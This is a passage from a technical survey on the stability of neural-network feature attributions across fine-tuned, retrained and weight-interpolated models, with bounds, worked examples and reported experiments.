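SmoothGrad averages the scores over many noisy copies of the input, which switch at different points along the path. Here the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on both features. With an exact average over the noise, the scores change smoothly. With 50 random copies, the single jump becomes up to 50 jumps of about 0.03 each.

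Whether integrated gradients jump depends on the reference. With a zero reference, they equal the input gradient in this example and jump with it. This is because the network has no biases, so the unit switches at the same t for every point between zero and the input. With a reference of (0.5, 0), the unit switches at different values of t for different points, and the attributions change continuously.

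### From shifted data to shifted gradients

Meyer and colleagues turned the speed formula into a bound on the difference between two trained networks. They wanted to know how much explanations change when a company updates a model on slightly different data. For example, someone denied a loan because of low income might work to raise their income, then find that the updated model gives more weight to credit history.

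Their Theorem 1 limits how far the weights move:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(Lₓ · d(D₁, D₂) / γ) + C.

The distance d between the datasets is the average distance between their examples after the best one-to-one pairing. Lₓ is an upper limit on how fast the first model's loss can change with the data. The constant γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty γ‖θ‖² that training adds to the loss. C depends on the difference between the lowest losses on the two datasets and is zero if those losses are equal.

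Shifting the data raises the loss at the old weights θ₁ by at most Lₓ·d, so their loss cannot be far above the minimum of the new loss. Weight decay gives the loss a second derivative of at least 2γ in every direction. Moving a distance r away from the minimum therefore raises the loss by at least γr², which limits how far θ₁ can be from the new minimum. Quadrupling the weight decay halves this bound on the distance, and quadrupling the dataset shift doubles it.

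The theorem assumes that training minimises the penalised loss, that this loss is quadratic near its minimum, and that each dataset has a unique minimum. Training from two different random seeds violates the last assumption. If both runs use the same data, d and C are both zero, so the theorem implies identical weights, but separately trained networks end up far apart. The theorem is plausible for fine-tuning, where training on the new data starts from θ₁, but it cannot bound the distance between independently trained solutions.

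The next step works for any two solutions if the activation function is smooth. Meyer and colleagues define the gradient-parameter Lipschitz constant 𝓛 as the average size of the mixed derivative, ‖∇_θ∇ₓf(x; θ)‖, over inputs x and over weights θ on the straight segment between the solutions. By their Lemma 1,

E‖∇ₓf(x; θ₂) − ∇ₓf(x; θ₁)‖ ≤ 𝓛 · ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖,

where E is the average over inputs. The proof integrates the speed along the segment, so the same right-hand side also limits the average length of the attribution path. This makes the lemma one of the few results that apply to the points between two networks. The constant is hard to interpret, however, when the segment crosses a high loss barrier.

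To see what controls 𝓛, take one hidden unit with a smooth activation h, incoming weights w and outgoing weight v. It adds v·h′(w·x)·w to the input gradient. The derivative of this expression with respect to v is h′(w·x)·w, and with respect to w it is

v·h′(w·x)·I + v·h″(w·x)·wxᵀ.

The terms with h′ grow with the weights, and the last term grows with the curvature h″ as well. Meyer and colleagues' Theorem 2 combines these terms for a network with one hidden layer and independent standard normal inputs:

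𝓛 ≤ E‖θ‖ + β · E φ(θ), with φ(θ) = √Σᵢⱼ(vⱼwⱼᵢ)².

Here β is an upper limit on h″, and the averages run over the segment. The curvature term should also contain a factor of √d, where d is now the number of features, because the matrix wxᵀ grows with the length of x, which is about √d for such inputs. The published proof omits this factor. The correction does not change the qualitative prediction that smaller weights and smoother activations make gradients more stable. Meyer and colleagues intend the bounds for predictions of this kind and do not expect them to be numerically tight.

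### What integration misses in ReLU networks

Lemma 1 relies on the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers a total change by integrating a derivative. This fails if the function jumps. In the example with one switching unit, the gradient's derivative is (0, 0) before t = 1/4 and (0, 4) after it. Its integral is (0, 3), but the gradient changes by (1, 2) because it also jumps by (1, −1) at t = 1/4.

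Between t = 0.2 and t = 0.3, the error is large enough to break the inequality, since the integrated speed is 0.2 but the two gradients are 1.28 apart. Averaging over inputs does not fix this either. One example is f = relu(x + b), where x is standard normal and the bias b goes from 0 to 1. The mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, so 𝓛 is zero. But the gradient changes from 0 to 1 for every x between −1 and 0, which is 34% of all inputs.

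Meyer and colleagues exclude ReLU from Theorem 2 but state Lemma 1 without this restriction. Estimating 𝓛 for a ReLU network with standard automatic differentiation will miss the jumps in the same way. Comparing the attributions themselves at neighbouring grid points avoids the problem.

The same problem arises in research on how gradients vary with the input. The matrix of second derivatives of a piecewise linear function is zero everywhere except at the borders between its linear regions (*Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation*, 2021). *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) therefore uses the difference between the gradients of two adjacent regions in place of the second derivative. The same correction works for a weight path, where the length is the integral of the speed plus the sizes of all jumps. In the example, this gives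 3 + 1.41 = 4.41.

### Experiments with fine-tuning and retraining

Meyer and colleagues tested their predictions on three tabular datasets: life expectancy by country (18 features), home-equity loan applications (23 features) and adult incomes (6 features). The networks had five layers of 50 units. The original life-expectancy training set ended before 2012, and the new one also included later years. For the other two datasets, the researchers shifted the data by adding random noise to the training examples.

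The next table gives results for life expectancy with a weight decay of 0.001. Retraining started from the original random initialisation. The gradient change is the average Euclidean distance between the two networks' input gradients.

| Second network | Activation | Weight change | Gradient change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | ReLU | 1.53 | 0.122 |
| Fine-tuned | Softplus, β = 10 | 1.37 | 0.096 |
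| Fine-tuned | Softplus, β = 5 | 1.23 | 0.070 |
| Retrained | ReLU | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| Retrained | Softplus, β = 10 | 2.60 | 0.102 |
| Retrained | Softplus, β = 5 | 1.97 | 0.076 |

As predicted, networks with smoother activations show smaller changes in both columns. However, the distance between the weights does not predict the gradient change well. Retraining a ReLU network moves the weights 2.3 times as far as fine-tuning does, but increases the gradient change by less than a quarter. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the retrained networks are still similar on inputs like those in the test set. Much of the extra distance may lie in directions that hardly affect the loss.

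Weight decay had the largest effect. In retrained ReLU networks, the gradient change was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with weight decay of 0.001, and 0.003 with weight decay of 0.01. Test accuracy stayed between 92% and 94%, so it did not reflect these differences in stability.

Part of the improvement is probably due to scale, because weight decay shrinks both the weights and the gradients. Measures that ignore scale improved much less. For the top three features, the average sign agreement of the input gradients rose only from 0.63 without weight decay to 0.73 with the strongest setting. Softplus with β = 5 and weaker weight decay reached 0.77. The share of test cases in which both networks had the same top three features with the same signs rose from 19% to 30% with weight decay and reached 39% with softplus.

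The choice of attribution method also mattered. On the loan data, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and ReLU networks, the input gradient gave the same top five features with the same signs in 1% of cases, Kernel SHAP in 9% and SmoothGrad in 90%. LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around an input, did so in 7%. Some of the disagreement for LIME and Kernel SHAP may be sampling noise.

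All of these numbers measure differences between endpoints, since Meyer and colleagues did not interpolate between the networks. They did compare the retrained network's gradients with those of the finished original after each pass over the data. The similarity peaked after about 20 passes of retraining, whether the original had trained for 20 passes or 60. In the 60-pass case, further training then reduced the similarity. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the original all made the gradients less similar.

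### When close outputs imply close attributions

Removal-based methods give similar attributions for two models if the models' outputs are similar on every input the method evaluates. If those outputs differ by at most ε between the models, an occlusion score differs by at most 2ε, because it is the difference between two outputs. The same limit applies to Shapley values, which average such differences. With d features, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores is at most 2ε√d.

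*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves this bound for occlusion, Shapley values and the related Banzhaf values. The bound is half as large for RISE, which averages the model's outputs over random feature subsets that include a given feature.

With a fixed reference input, exact Shapley values depend on the network's outputs for at most 2ᵈ inputs, each of which combines real and reference values. These outputs are continuous in t, even in a ReLU network, so the bound implies that the Shapley values don't jump along a weight path. In the example with one switching unit, the outputs change by at most 0.2 between t = 0.2 and t = 0.3, which limits the change in the Shapley values to at most 0.57. They change by 0.14, while the gradient changes by 1.28.

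The inputs on which the models must agree can be unrealistic. Replacing income with zero and keeping every other entry in a loan application may produce an applicant unlike any in the data. Test accuracy provides no information about the outputs for such applicants. Lin and colleagues quantify the problem. Suppose two models differ by at most ε on realistic inputs, their outputs lie between −B and B, and a share Q of the filled-in inputs is realistic. The averaged outputs for a set of features then differ by at most

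Q·ε + (1 − Q)·2B.

If ε = 0.01, B = 1 and Q = 0.9, the bound is 0.209, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth of filled-in inputs that are unrealistic. Drawing the missing values from their distribution given the known features keeps the filled-in inputs realistic, so the models only need to be close on realistic data for their attributions to be close. Lin and colleagues confirmed that this kind of removal is less sensitive to changes in the model, in experiments with logistic regressions that were close on realistic data. However, the distribution is harder to estimate, and the attributions can become more sensitive to changes in the input.

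The worst-case bound is the same for occlusion and Shapley values, but the same change can affect them very differently. Suppose only the output for the complete input changes, by δ. All d occlusion scores then change by δ, which moves the list of scores by √d·δ. Each Shapley value changes by δ/d, which moves the list by δ/√d. For the 23 features of the loan data, these distances are 4.8δ and 0.21δ. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative, because the bounds cover every possible change of a given size.

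Attributions should change when the function does. Lin and colleagues also tested this by replacing the trained weights of a wine-quality network with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing the new attributions with the originals. Removal-based attributions lost similarity to the originals faster than integrated gradients or gradient times input did.

Two functions can have close outputs without having close gradients. Suppose a small tent is added to a function of one variable, rising with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = δ and falling back to zero at x = 2δ. The output changes by at most δ, but the gradient changes by 1 in magnitude on both sides of the tent. Three ReLU units can build the tent, with slope changes of 1, −2 and 1. As δ shrinks to zero, the outputs converge to those of the original function. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) covers the general case, in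 which a linear piece shrinks to nothing and the jumps in slope on either side of it add up in the limit function. For the tent, the jumps add up to zero, so it leaves no kink in the limit.

A limit on curvature excludes such tents. Suppose that the gradients of f and g each change by at most β per unit of distance, which makes both functions β-smooth. Here β describes the whole network, not one activation function. Suppose also that f and g differ by at most ε within a radius r of the input x. Their difference q = f − g is then 2β-smooth. If u is the unit vector in the direction of ∇q(x), the following inequalities hold:

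q(x + ru) ≥ q(x) + r‖∇q(x)‖ − βr²,

q(x − ru) ≤ q(x) − r‖∇q(x)‖ + βr².

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2r‖∇q(x)‖ − 2βr² on the right. The left side is at most 2ε, because q lies between −ε and ε. Therefore

‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ ε/r + βr.

The right-hand side, ε/r + βr, is smallest at r = √(ε/β), where it equals 2√(βε). This bound requires the outputs to be close everywhere within at least that radius of x, not only at x. If they are close only within a smaller radius r, the weaker bound ε/r + βr still applies.

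With ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the gradients differ by at most 0.2, and the required radius is 0.1. With β = 100, the bound is 2 and the radius is 0.01. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires outputs four times closer, whereas for removal-based methods, outputs twice as close are enough.

This result limits how far apart the gradients can be at any two points of a weight path, but not the total distance they travel along it. If a path has m steps that each change the outputs by at most ε/m, the bound is 2√(βε/m) for each step and 2√(βεm) for all of them together, which grows without limit as m increases. The gradients could therefore move back and forth many times while the outputs barely change.

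A ReLU network has no finite β, but averaging its output over Gaussian noise makes it smooth. Myana and colleagues use this standard technique to extend their theory to ReLU networks, and they note that SmoothGrad estimates exactly the gradient of the averaged network. The averaging also removes the square root. The averaged gradient equals E[f(x + ξ)·ξ]/σ², where ξ is the noise and σ is its standard deviation. This expression contains no derivative of f, so if the outputs of two networks differ by at most ε on all noisy inputs, their SmoothGrad attributions differ by at most √(2/π)·ε/σ, or about 0.8ε/σ. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, that is about 0.08. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad was so stable in Meyer and colleagues' experiments.

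### Why robustness to input changes is not enough

Several papers from 2026 connect curvature with stable attributions, but they change the input and leave the weights fixed. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse a model with one layer, f = h(w·x). Its gradient is h′(w·x)·w, and if the input changes from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most

max|h″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

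If the weights change from w to w′ instead, the same steps give

(max|h′| + max|h″| · ‖w‖ · ‖x‖) · ‖w′ − w‖.

Lower curvature reduces both bounds and can bring the first to zero, but the slope h′ keeps the second above zero. Similarly, the input gradient of f = w·x is w, so it changes whenever the weights do.

Bhusal and colleagues also used adversarial training, which trains image classifiers on deliberately disturbed images. The attributions became more stable when the input changed but often less stable relative to changes in the logits. For the input gradient on Fashion-MNIST, their measure of instability relative to the logits rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps lowered it to 11.77.

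Myana and colleagues change the attribution method instead of the network. At each point between the reference and the input, they distribute the change in output among the features, with larger shares for features with larger squared gradients. A temperature setting controls how unequal the shares are. Averaged over their tests, the attributions were about 47 times as stable under input changes as those of the next-best method. At very high temperatures, however, every feature gets nearly the same share, so the scores are stable but uninformative. Choosing a method by its stability along a weight path would have the same weakness.

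The two kinds of stability can conflict, most clearly when the learning rate changes. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, large learning rates lead SGD to solutions with lower curvature in the inputs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ten classes of ImageNet, the largest change in normalised gradients that an attacker could cause fell from 0.61 to 0.10, while accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. The benefit often did not extend to attributions based on a transformer's attention weights. In Meyer and colleagues' retraining experiments, by contrast, higher learning rates made the gradients of the original and retrained networks less similar. The datasets and networks are too different for a direct comparison, but both results are compatible with Lemma 1, which bounds the gradient change by a product that depends on both the curvature and the distance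 between two solutions. A high learning rate may reduce the curvature and still increase the distance.

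## How much attributions differ between separately trained networks

Along any path between two networks, even after permutation alignment, attributions must change at least as much as they differ between the two endpoints. Researchers have measured this difference by training networks separately and comparing the finished ones. These comparisons don't cover the networks in between, where attributions could change much more.

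### New seeds and missing examples

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, tested how much input gradients differ between networks when training varies in one of two seemingly harmless ways: a new random seed for the initial weights, or the removal of a single training example. For each of five tabular datasets and each type of change, they trained 500 networks, drew 24 at random and compared all 276 pairs. As a baseline, they compared a single network's gradients for different inputs.

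The first column of numbers in the table gives the share of test cases on which 24 networks with different seeds did not all make the same prediction. The last three columns give average rank correlations.

| Dataset | Conflicting predictions | New seed | One example removed | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57% | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Seizure | 6% | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
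| Warfarin | 10% | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Adult | 9% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

How much attributions differ between separately trained networks depends heavily on the dataset. On the Adult income data, most of the feature ranking stays the same when a network is retrained with a new seed. On the Seizure data, two networks' gradients for the same input are hardly more alike than one network's gradients for two different inputs. On German Credit, which has only 800 training examples, two networks with different seeds share on average 1.35 of their top five features, and networks whose training data differ by one example share fewer than 2.5.

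The results for images are just as mixed. For microscope images of bowel tissue, gradients from networks with different seeds had an average structural similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.18 for gradients of different images in the same network. For Fashion-MNIST, the averages were 0.25 between networks and 0.50 between images, so changing the network altered the gradients more than changing the image.

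How often two networks' predictions conflict is a poor guide to how much their attributions differ. The Seizure networks conflict on fewer cases than the Adult networks, but their gradients agree far less. In their 2022 work on explanatory multiplicity, Brunet and colleagues also concluded that disagreement between models' predictions does not reliably indicate disagreement between their explanations. A bank that only checks whether its retrained model makes the same decisions could therefore miss a large change in the reasons it gives to applicants.

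### When the noise is larger than the signal

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 ResNet18 networks from different random weights on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their validation accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, the researchers calculated the average attribution map μ over the networks and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's score. They then divided the length of one by the length of the other:

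signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖.

For input gradients, the signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. The maps were no less noisy for images that the networks classified well. The researchers were mainly concerned that people treat such maps as evidence about the data, when much of the detail comes from the random initialization.

The ratio also gives an estimate of the endpoint gap. Suppose that the maps a and b of two networks deviate independently from the same average. Then

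E[a·b] = ‖μ‖² and E‖a − b‖² = 2‖σ‖².

For a ratio of 0.59, this implies a typical cosine similarity of about 0.24, after a small correction because μ averages only 30 networks. The gap between two networks' gradients is then about 1.2 times the length of one gradient, compared with 1.4 times for two unrelated gradients of equal length. Along any path between two such networks, the input gradient must therefore typically change by more than its own length in total.

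The next table gives the measured ratios for Imagenette, with rough estimates of the cosine similarity, calculated in the same way, in the last column. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which uses a single reference. The SmoothGrad row is for integrated gradients with noise averaging.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Estimated cosine, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
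| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | 0.85 |

Only Grad-CAM has a ratio clearly above 1. Even 30 unrelated maps would have a ratio of about 0.18, because their average would not be exactly zero. SHAP's lowest value, 0.25 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, is not far above that. Woerl and colleagues point out that a low ratio does not make SHAP a bad method, because a method that accurately identifies the features a network uses will also pick up more of the differences between networks.

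Grad-CAM's lead may be partly an artefact of setting negative scores to zero. The maps of different networks therefore cannot cancel out in the average as signed scores can, and even unrelated maps would have some positive similarity.

Adding noise averaging to integrated gradients did not raise the ratio for any of the three networks on Imagenette, although SmoothGrad was by far the most stable method in Meyer and colleagues' retraining experiments on loan data. Their retrained networks started from the same weights as the originals, while the Imagenette networks started from different weights. This difference may also explain why softplus, which made gradients more stable in those experiments, shows no clear benefit here. The VGG19 networks in the table use softplus, but their input gradients are no more consistent than those of ResNet18.

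### Initial weights, data order and dropout

A new seed usually changes several random choices at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied three of them separately: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each choice, they trained a pool of 100 networks that varied only in that choice, and they trained a fourth pool in which all three varied. They did this on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and three tabular datasets, with four batch sizes for each dataset.

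They computed attributions using input gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the network one layer at a time. They then measured how much the top 5 to 25% of features overlapped between networks. They included only networks within a set tolerance of the best accuracy in their pool, and compared two networks only on inputs for which both predicted the same class. The remaining differences therefore can't come from poorly trained networks or different predictions.

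On the tabular data, varying the initial weights or everything at once generally gave the lowest overlap, while varying only the data order or dropout gave higher overlap. All four methods showed similar patterns. Varying the initial weights also tended to leave the fewest networks close to the best accuracy, so even a small set of similarly accurate networks can have very different attributions.

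On the image datasets, the three sources differed much less. Of the two explanations Apicella and colleagues suggest, the more plausible is that convolutional networks learn similar basic visual features from any starting point. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the tabular and image networks had different architectures. The other explanation is that maps with thousands of values agree more often by chance, but two random sets that each contain 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, whether there are 64 features or 3,072.

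Woerl and colleagues also tested the effect of initial weights in networks trained on images. Starting about 30 ResNet18 networks from the same weights, rather than different ones, raised the signal-to-noise ratio for input gradients from 0.69 to 0.83. The size of this effect is uncertain, because their first set of networks with different initial weights had a ratio of 0.59, and the gap between 0.59 and 0.69 is almost as large as the effect. The noise was larger than the signal with or without shared initial weights. This fits Frankle and colleagues' earlier finding that sharing initial weights is not enough to make most networks linearly connected.

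### Noise from the explanation method

Some of the measured gap may come from the explanation method rather than the networks. Hwang and colleagues separated these two sources using Shapley values. To measure model noise, they retrained the model with five seeds and kept the explanation method's settings fixed. To measure explainer noise, they kept one trained model and drew five different sets of 100 background examples, which supply the values for removed features.

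Model noise was generally larger on the two small datasets, German Credit (988 cases) and Diabetes (392 cases), with exceptions for some model types. Explainer noise was larger on the two datasets with about 45,000 cases. A likely reason is that training on more data makes models differ less, while the number of background examples stayed the same.

Explainer noise can change even the top-ranked feature. For one trained transformer on Give Me Some Credit, a large dataset of borrowers, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs of explainer runs, compared with 4% on German Credit. Someone who retrained the Give Me Some Credit model and drew new background examples each time would have mistaken many of these changes for differences between networks.

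A larger background dataset reduces these differences. With 1,600 background examples instead of 100, the share of pairs with different top-three features on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all the training data as background reduced the share to almost zero. On German Credit, about 9 to 13% of pairs for neural networks still differed under most sampling methods. With 16 features there are 65,536 feature subsets, and the software evaluated at most 1,024 of them.

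Computing input gradients involves no random sampling, so the differences in input gradients in the experiments of Black and colleagues and Woerl and colleagues come entirely from the networks. The low ratios for SHAP are harder to interpret because sampling noise may have contributed to them.

### What makes the gap smaller or larger

To study the effect of architecture, Woerl and colleagues designed small convolutional networks with one to four layers and 4 to 128 filters per layer. They trained 20 copies of each design on Fashion-MNIST and computed input gradients. The gradients' signal-to-noise ratio rose roughly with the square root of the network's width. The researchers attribute this to averaging, because a wide network combines many parallel computations whose random variations partly cancel out.

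Adding layers lowered the ratio, and adding ReLU or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, lowered it sharply. The most consistent designs were linear models whose loss has no separate local minima. The effect of depth depends on the attribution method. On Imagenette, ResNet101 had noisier input gradients than ResNet18 but more consistent Grad-CAM maps from the last layer. These maps are coarse and are computed from derivatives that pass through only the end of the network.

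More training data probably reduces the differences in attributions between separately trained networks. Hwang and colleagues found lower model noise on large datasets, which supports this, but their datasets also differ in other respects. Apicella and colleagues cite 2023 work by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations from equally accurate models became more stable as training data increased. Averaging attributions over several networks, as Ley and colleagues do, can also reduce the differences.

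Some experiments have found that attributions agree well between retrained networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained networks to predict how authentic people would rate AI-generated images. For each of six architectures, they trained ten versions with different seeds and different splits of 1,367 images. They compared maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks groups of pixels. Within most of the architectures that predicted authenticity well, the maps were stable across versions, especially for EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. The maps were also more consistent for images that people considered more authentic.

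However, the design favours agreement because all ten versions of an architecture used the same frozen pretrained network, and training changed only a small prediction module on top. For Grad-CAM, the maps Aᵏ from the last convolutional layer were therefore identical in all ten versions, and only their weights αₖ could differ. Small gaps in this setting are reassuring for people who adapt a shared pretrained model, but weak evidence about networks trained from scratch.

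Attributions from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the architectures predicted the ratings about equally well. These differences do not limit the length of any attribution path, because networks with different architectures have different sets of weights, so no weight path connects them.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used Shapley values to compare even more dissimilar models, looking only at cases where the models made the same prediction.

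| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 7% |
| Tree-based and tree-based | 0.72 | 10% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 49% |
| Neural and linear | 0.51 | 47% |

Two neural networks agreed only slightly better with each other than a neural network did with a tree-based model. This casts some doubt on Thackshanaramana's main claim that the type of model, rather than random variation in training, causes disagreement. Thackshanaramana also supports the claim by reporting perfect agreement between XGBoost models (ensembles of decision trees) trained with different seeds. But as Bensmail (2026) notes in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, boosted trees are deterministic unless training uses random subsets of rows or columns. With default settings, the different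 seeds probably produced identical models.

### Separate clusters or a continuous range

An average similarity can't show whether networks scatter around one explanation or fall into several distinct groups. Bensmail looked for such groups in 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Each model used a different combination of 100 data splits and 100 regularisation strengths. Varying the seed would have been pointless because a logistic regression with this kind of regularisation has a single optimum for a given dataset and strength.

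Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. The average cosine similarity between LIME attributions was 0.95 among strongly regularised models, 0.88 among weakly regularised ones and 0.83 between the two groups. The top genes still differed between the groups. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits, and never for weakly regularised ones.

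When Bensmail clustered the models by their attributions, the algorithm found two groups of models in every split with LIME, but between two and six with SHAP. Ordering the models by regularisation strength shows that their attributions change gradually, mostly over a hundredfold to thousandfold range of strengths. The counts differ because the algorithm divides this continuous range at somewhat arbitrary points, so Bensmail does not claim any particular number of groups.

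These logistic regressions come closer to an attribution path than any of the neural network comparisons. Their optimal weights vary continuously with the regularisation strength, so the 100 models in each split lie on a continuous weight path where every point is a trained model. Their SHAP values for the logit are linear in the weights, so the attributions vary continuously too. However, each explanation is an average over 200 patients, and a linear model lacks the hidden units that can make gradients jump in a deep network. The result still shows that apparent clusters of trained models can belong to one continuous path.

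Bensmail also trained deep networks on the same data with different seeds. Most agreed on the direction of the attributions, but a minority had the opposite direction. These attributions explain the logit of one class, whereas the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. One logit can therefore respond to a gene in opposite ways in two networks that predict the same probabilities. Explaining the difference between the logits would remove this ambiguity and any part of the endpoint gap that doesn't affect predictions.

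## Why constant loss does not keep attributions constant

Feature attributions often can't stay the same along a path with constant loss, even though every network on it is about as accurate as the two at the ends. Low-loss curves can connect separately trained classifiers whose input gradients point in very different directions, so those gradients must change along the way.

The loss is an average over the data, and for a classifier it depends only on the probability of the correct class. Attributions can also depend on how the network responds to inputs unlike any in the data, or on logits, which the probabilities don't fully determine. A change in the weights can therefore alter the attributions without changing the loss.

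### Two features that always agree

Suppose a bank's model receives each applicant's income twice, as x₁ from the application form and as x₂ from the tax office, in units of $10,000. The two figures agree for everyone in the data. The score is f = w·x with weights w = (1, 1), so an applicant with a $50,000 income scores 10.

The vector n = (10, −10) is orthogonal to every input in the data, because n·x = 10(x₁ − x₂) = 0. Adding t·n to the weights gives a straight weight path:

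w(t) = (1 + 10t, 1 − 10t).

Every applicant's score is the same at every t, and so are the training and test losses. But the input gradient is w(t).

| t | Score | Input gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | (1, 1) | (5, 5) |
| 0.1 | 10 | (2, 0) | (10, 0) |
| 0.5 | 10 | (6, −4) | (30, −20) |
| 1 | 10 | (11, −9) | (55, −45) |

The gradient moves a distance of 14.1, and lengthening n would increase this distance without limit. In a linear model with a zero reference, occlusion and Shapley values equal integrated gradients, so they diverge as integrated gradients do.

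These attributions describe a real change in the model. An applicant who reports 60,000 dollars when the tax office has 50,000 on file scores 11 at t = 0 and 21 at t = 1. This change doesn't affect the loss because the data contain no such applicant. The features don't have to agree perfectly for this to happen. If the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of 100 dollars, the change in score from t = 0 to t = 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the gradient still changes by 14.1.

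Ordinary training does not remove this freedom. The derivative of the loss on a single training example with respect to w is a multiple of x, so gradient steps on the loss never change the component of w along n. That component keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. This may be one reason Apicella and colleagues found low agreement on tabular data when they varied the initial weights, and why weight decay made gradients more stable in Meyer and colleagues' experiments.

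Some attributions stay constant on this path. A removal-based method that draws realistic values for missing features, like the one Lin and colleagues tested, fills in a missing copy of the income with the other copy's figure. Its Shapley values therefore split the credit equally between the two copies at every t, so they don't show which copy the model uses. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also argues that when the distribution of missing values is poorly estimated, the filled-in inputs lie mostly away from the data.

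Another option is to keep only the component of the gradient along directions in which the data vary. Here that component is (1, 1) at every t. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) relates the quality of gradient explanations to how closely the gradients align with these directions.

### The same freedom in deep networks

Attributions can vary much more at constant loss when the inputs are images than when they are two incomes. In MNIST, some pixels near the corners are black in every training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them have no effect on the training loss and can give those pixels any gradient. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves more generally that if the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, then for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on all the data and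 closely reproduces an arbitrary target explanation. This is possible because the data fix the gradient only along the surface, which leaves most of its components free.

The theorem concerns two classifiers, g and g̃, but a weight path can connect them. One larger network can contain both and output (1 − t)·g + t·g̃, so that only the last layer's weights change with t. As t goes from 0 to 1, the output on the data stays constant, while the gradient moves in a straight line from the original explanation to (nearly) the target.

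*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) gives a construction for hidden layers at any depth. Let h be the vector of activations entering a layer, with a 1 appended for the bias. If a matrix A satisfies Ah = 0 for every example in a dataset, adding A to the layer's weights leaves the network's outputs on that dataset unchanged, however large A is. Such matrices form a linear space, so the loss stays exactly constant along any straight path within it. The input gradient can still change, because a small change in the input may move h in a direction that A does not map to zero.

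Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how much of this freedom trained networks have, using MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 128 units. In the second and third layers, matrices with Ah = 0 accounted for only 0 to 7% of the weight dimensions once the networks were accurate. The share was 16 to 64% when they counted all changes to a single layer that leave the outputs constant to first order. In a smaller network, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far in such directions as in random ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

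Much of this extra freedom probably has little effect on attributions. In the second layer, most of it comes from ReLU units that are off for many inputs. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, so changing its incoming weights does not affect the gradient as long as the unit stays off. At least 93.8% of the directions also remained invariant when Lanzillotta and Hofmann doubled the dataset with unseen digits, and about 99% did on pure noise. Even removal-based attributions that use unrealistic inputs may therefore change little along these directions. However, Lanzillotta and Hofmann did not compute attributions. Their main networks also received compressed images without constant pixels, so the experiments are a weak test of the freedom in the first layer.

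### Adding one function to every logit

A classifier's logit gradients can also change without affecting the loss, even if the data cover every possible input. Adding the same number g(x) to the logit zₖ of every class k multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities pₖ, the loss and the gradient of the loss stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x). *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that g can be any function of the input.

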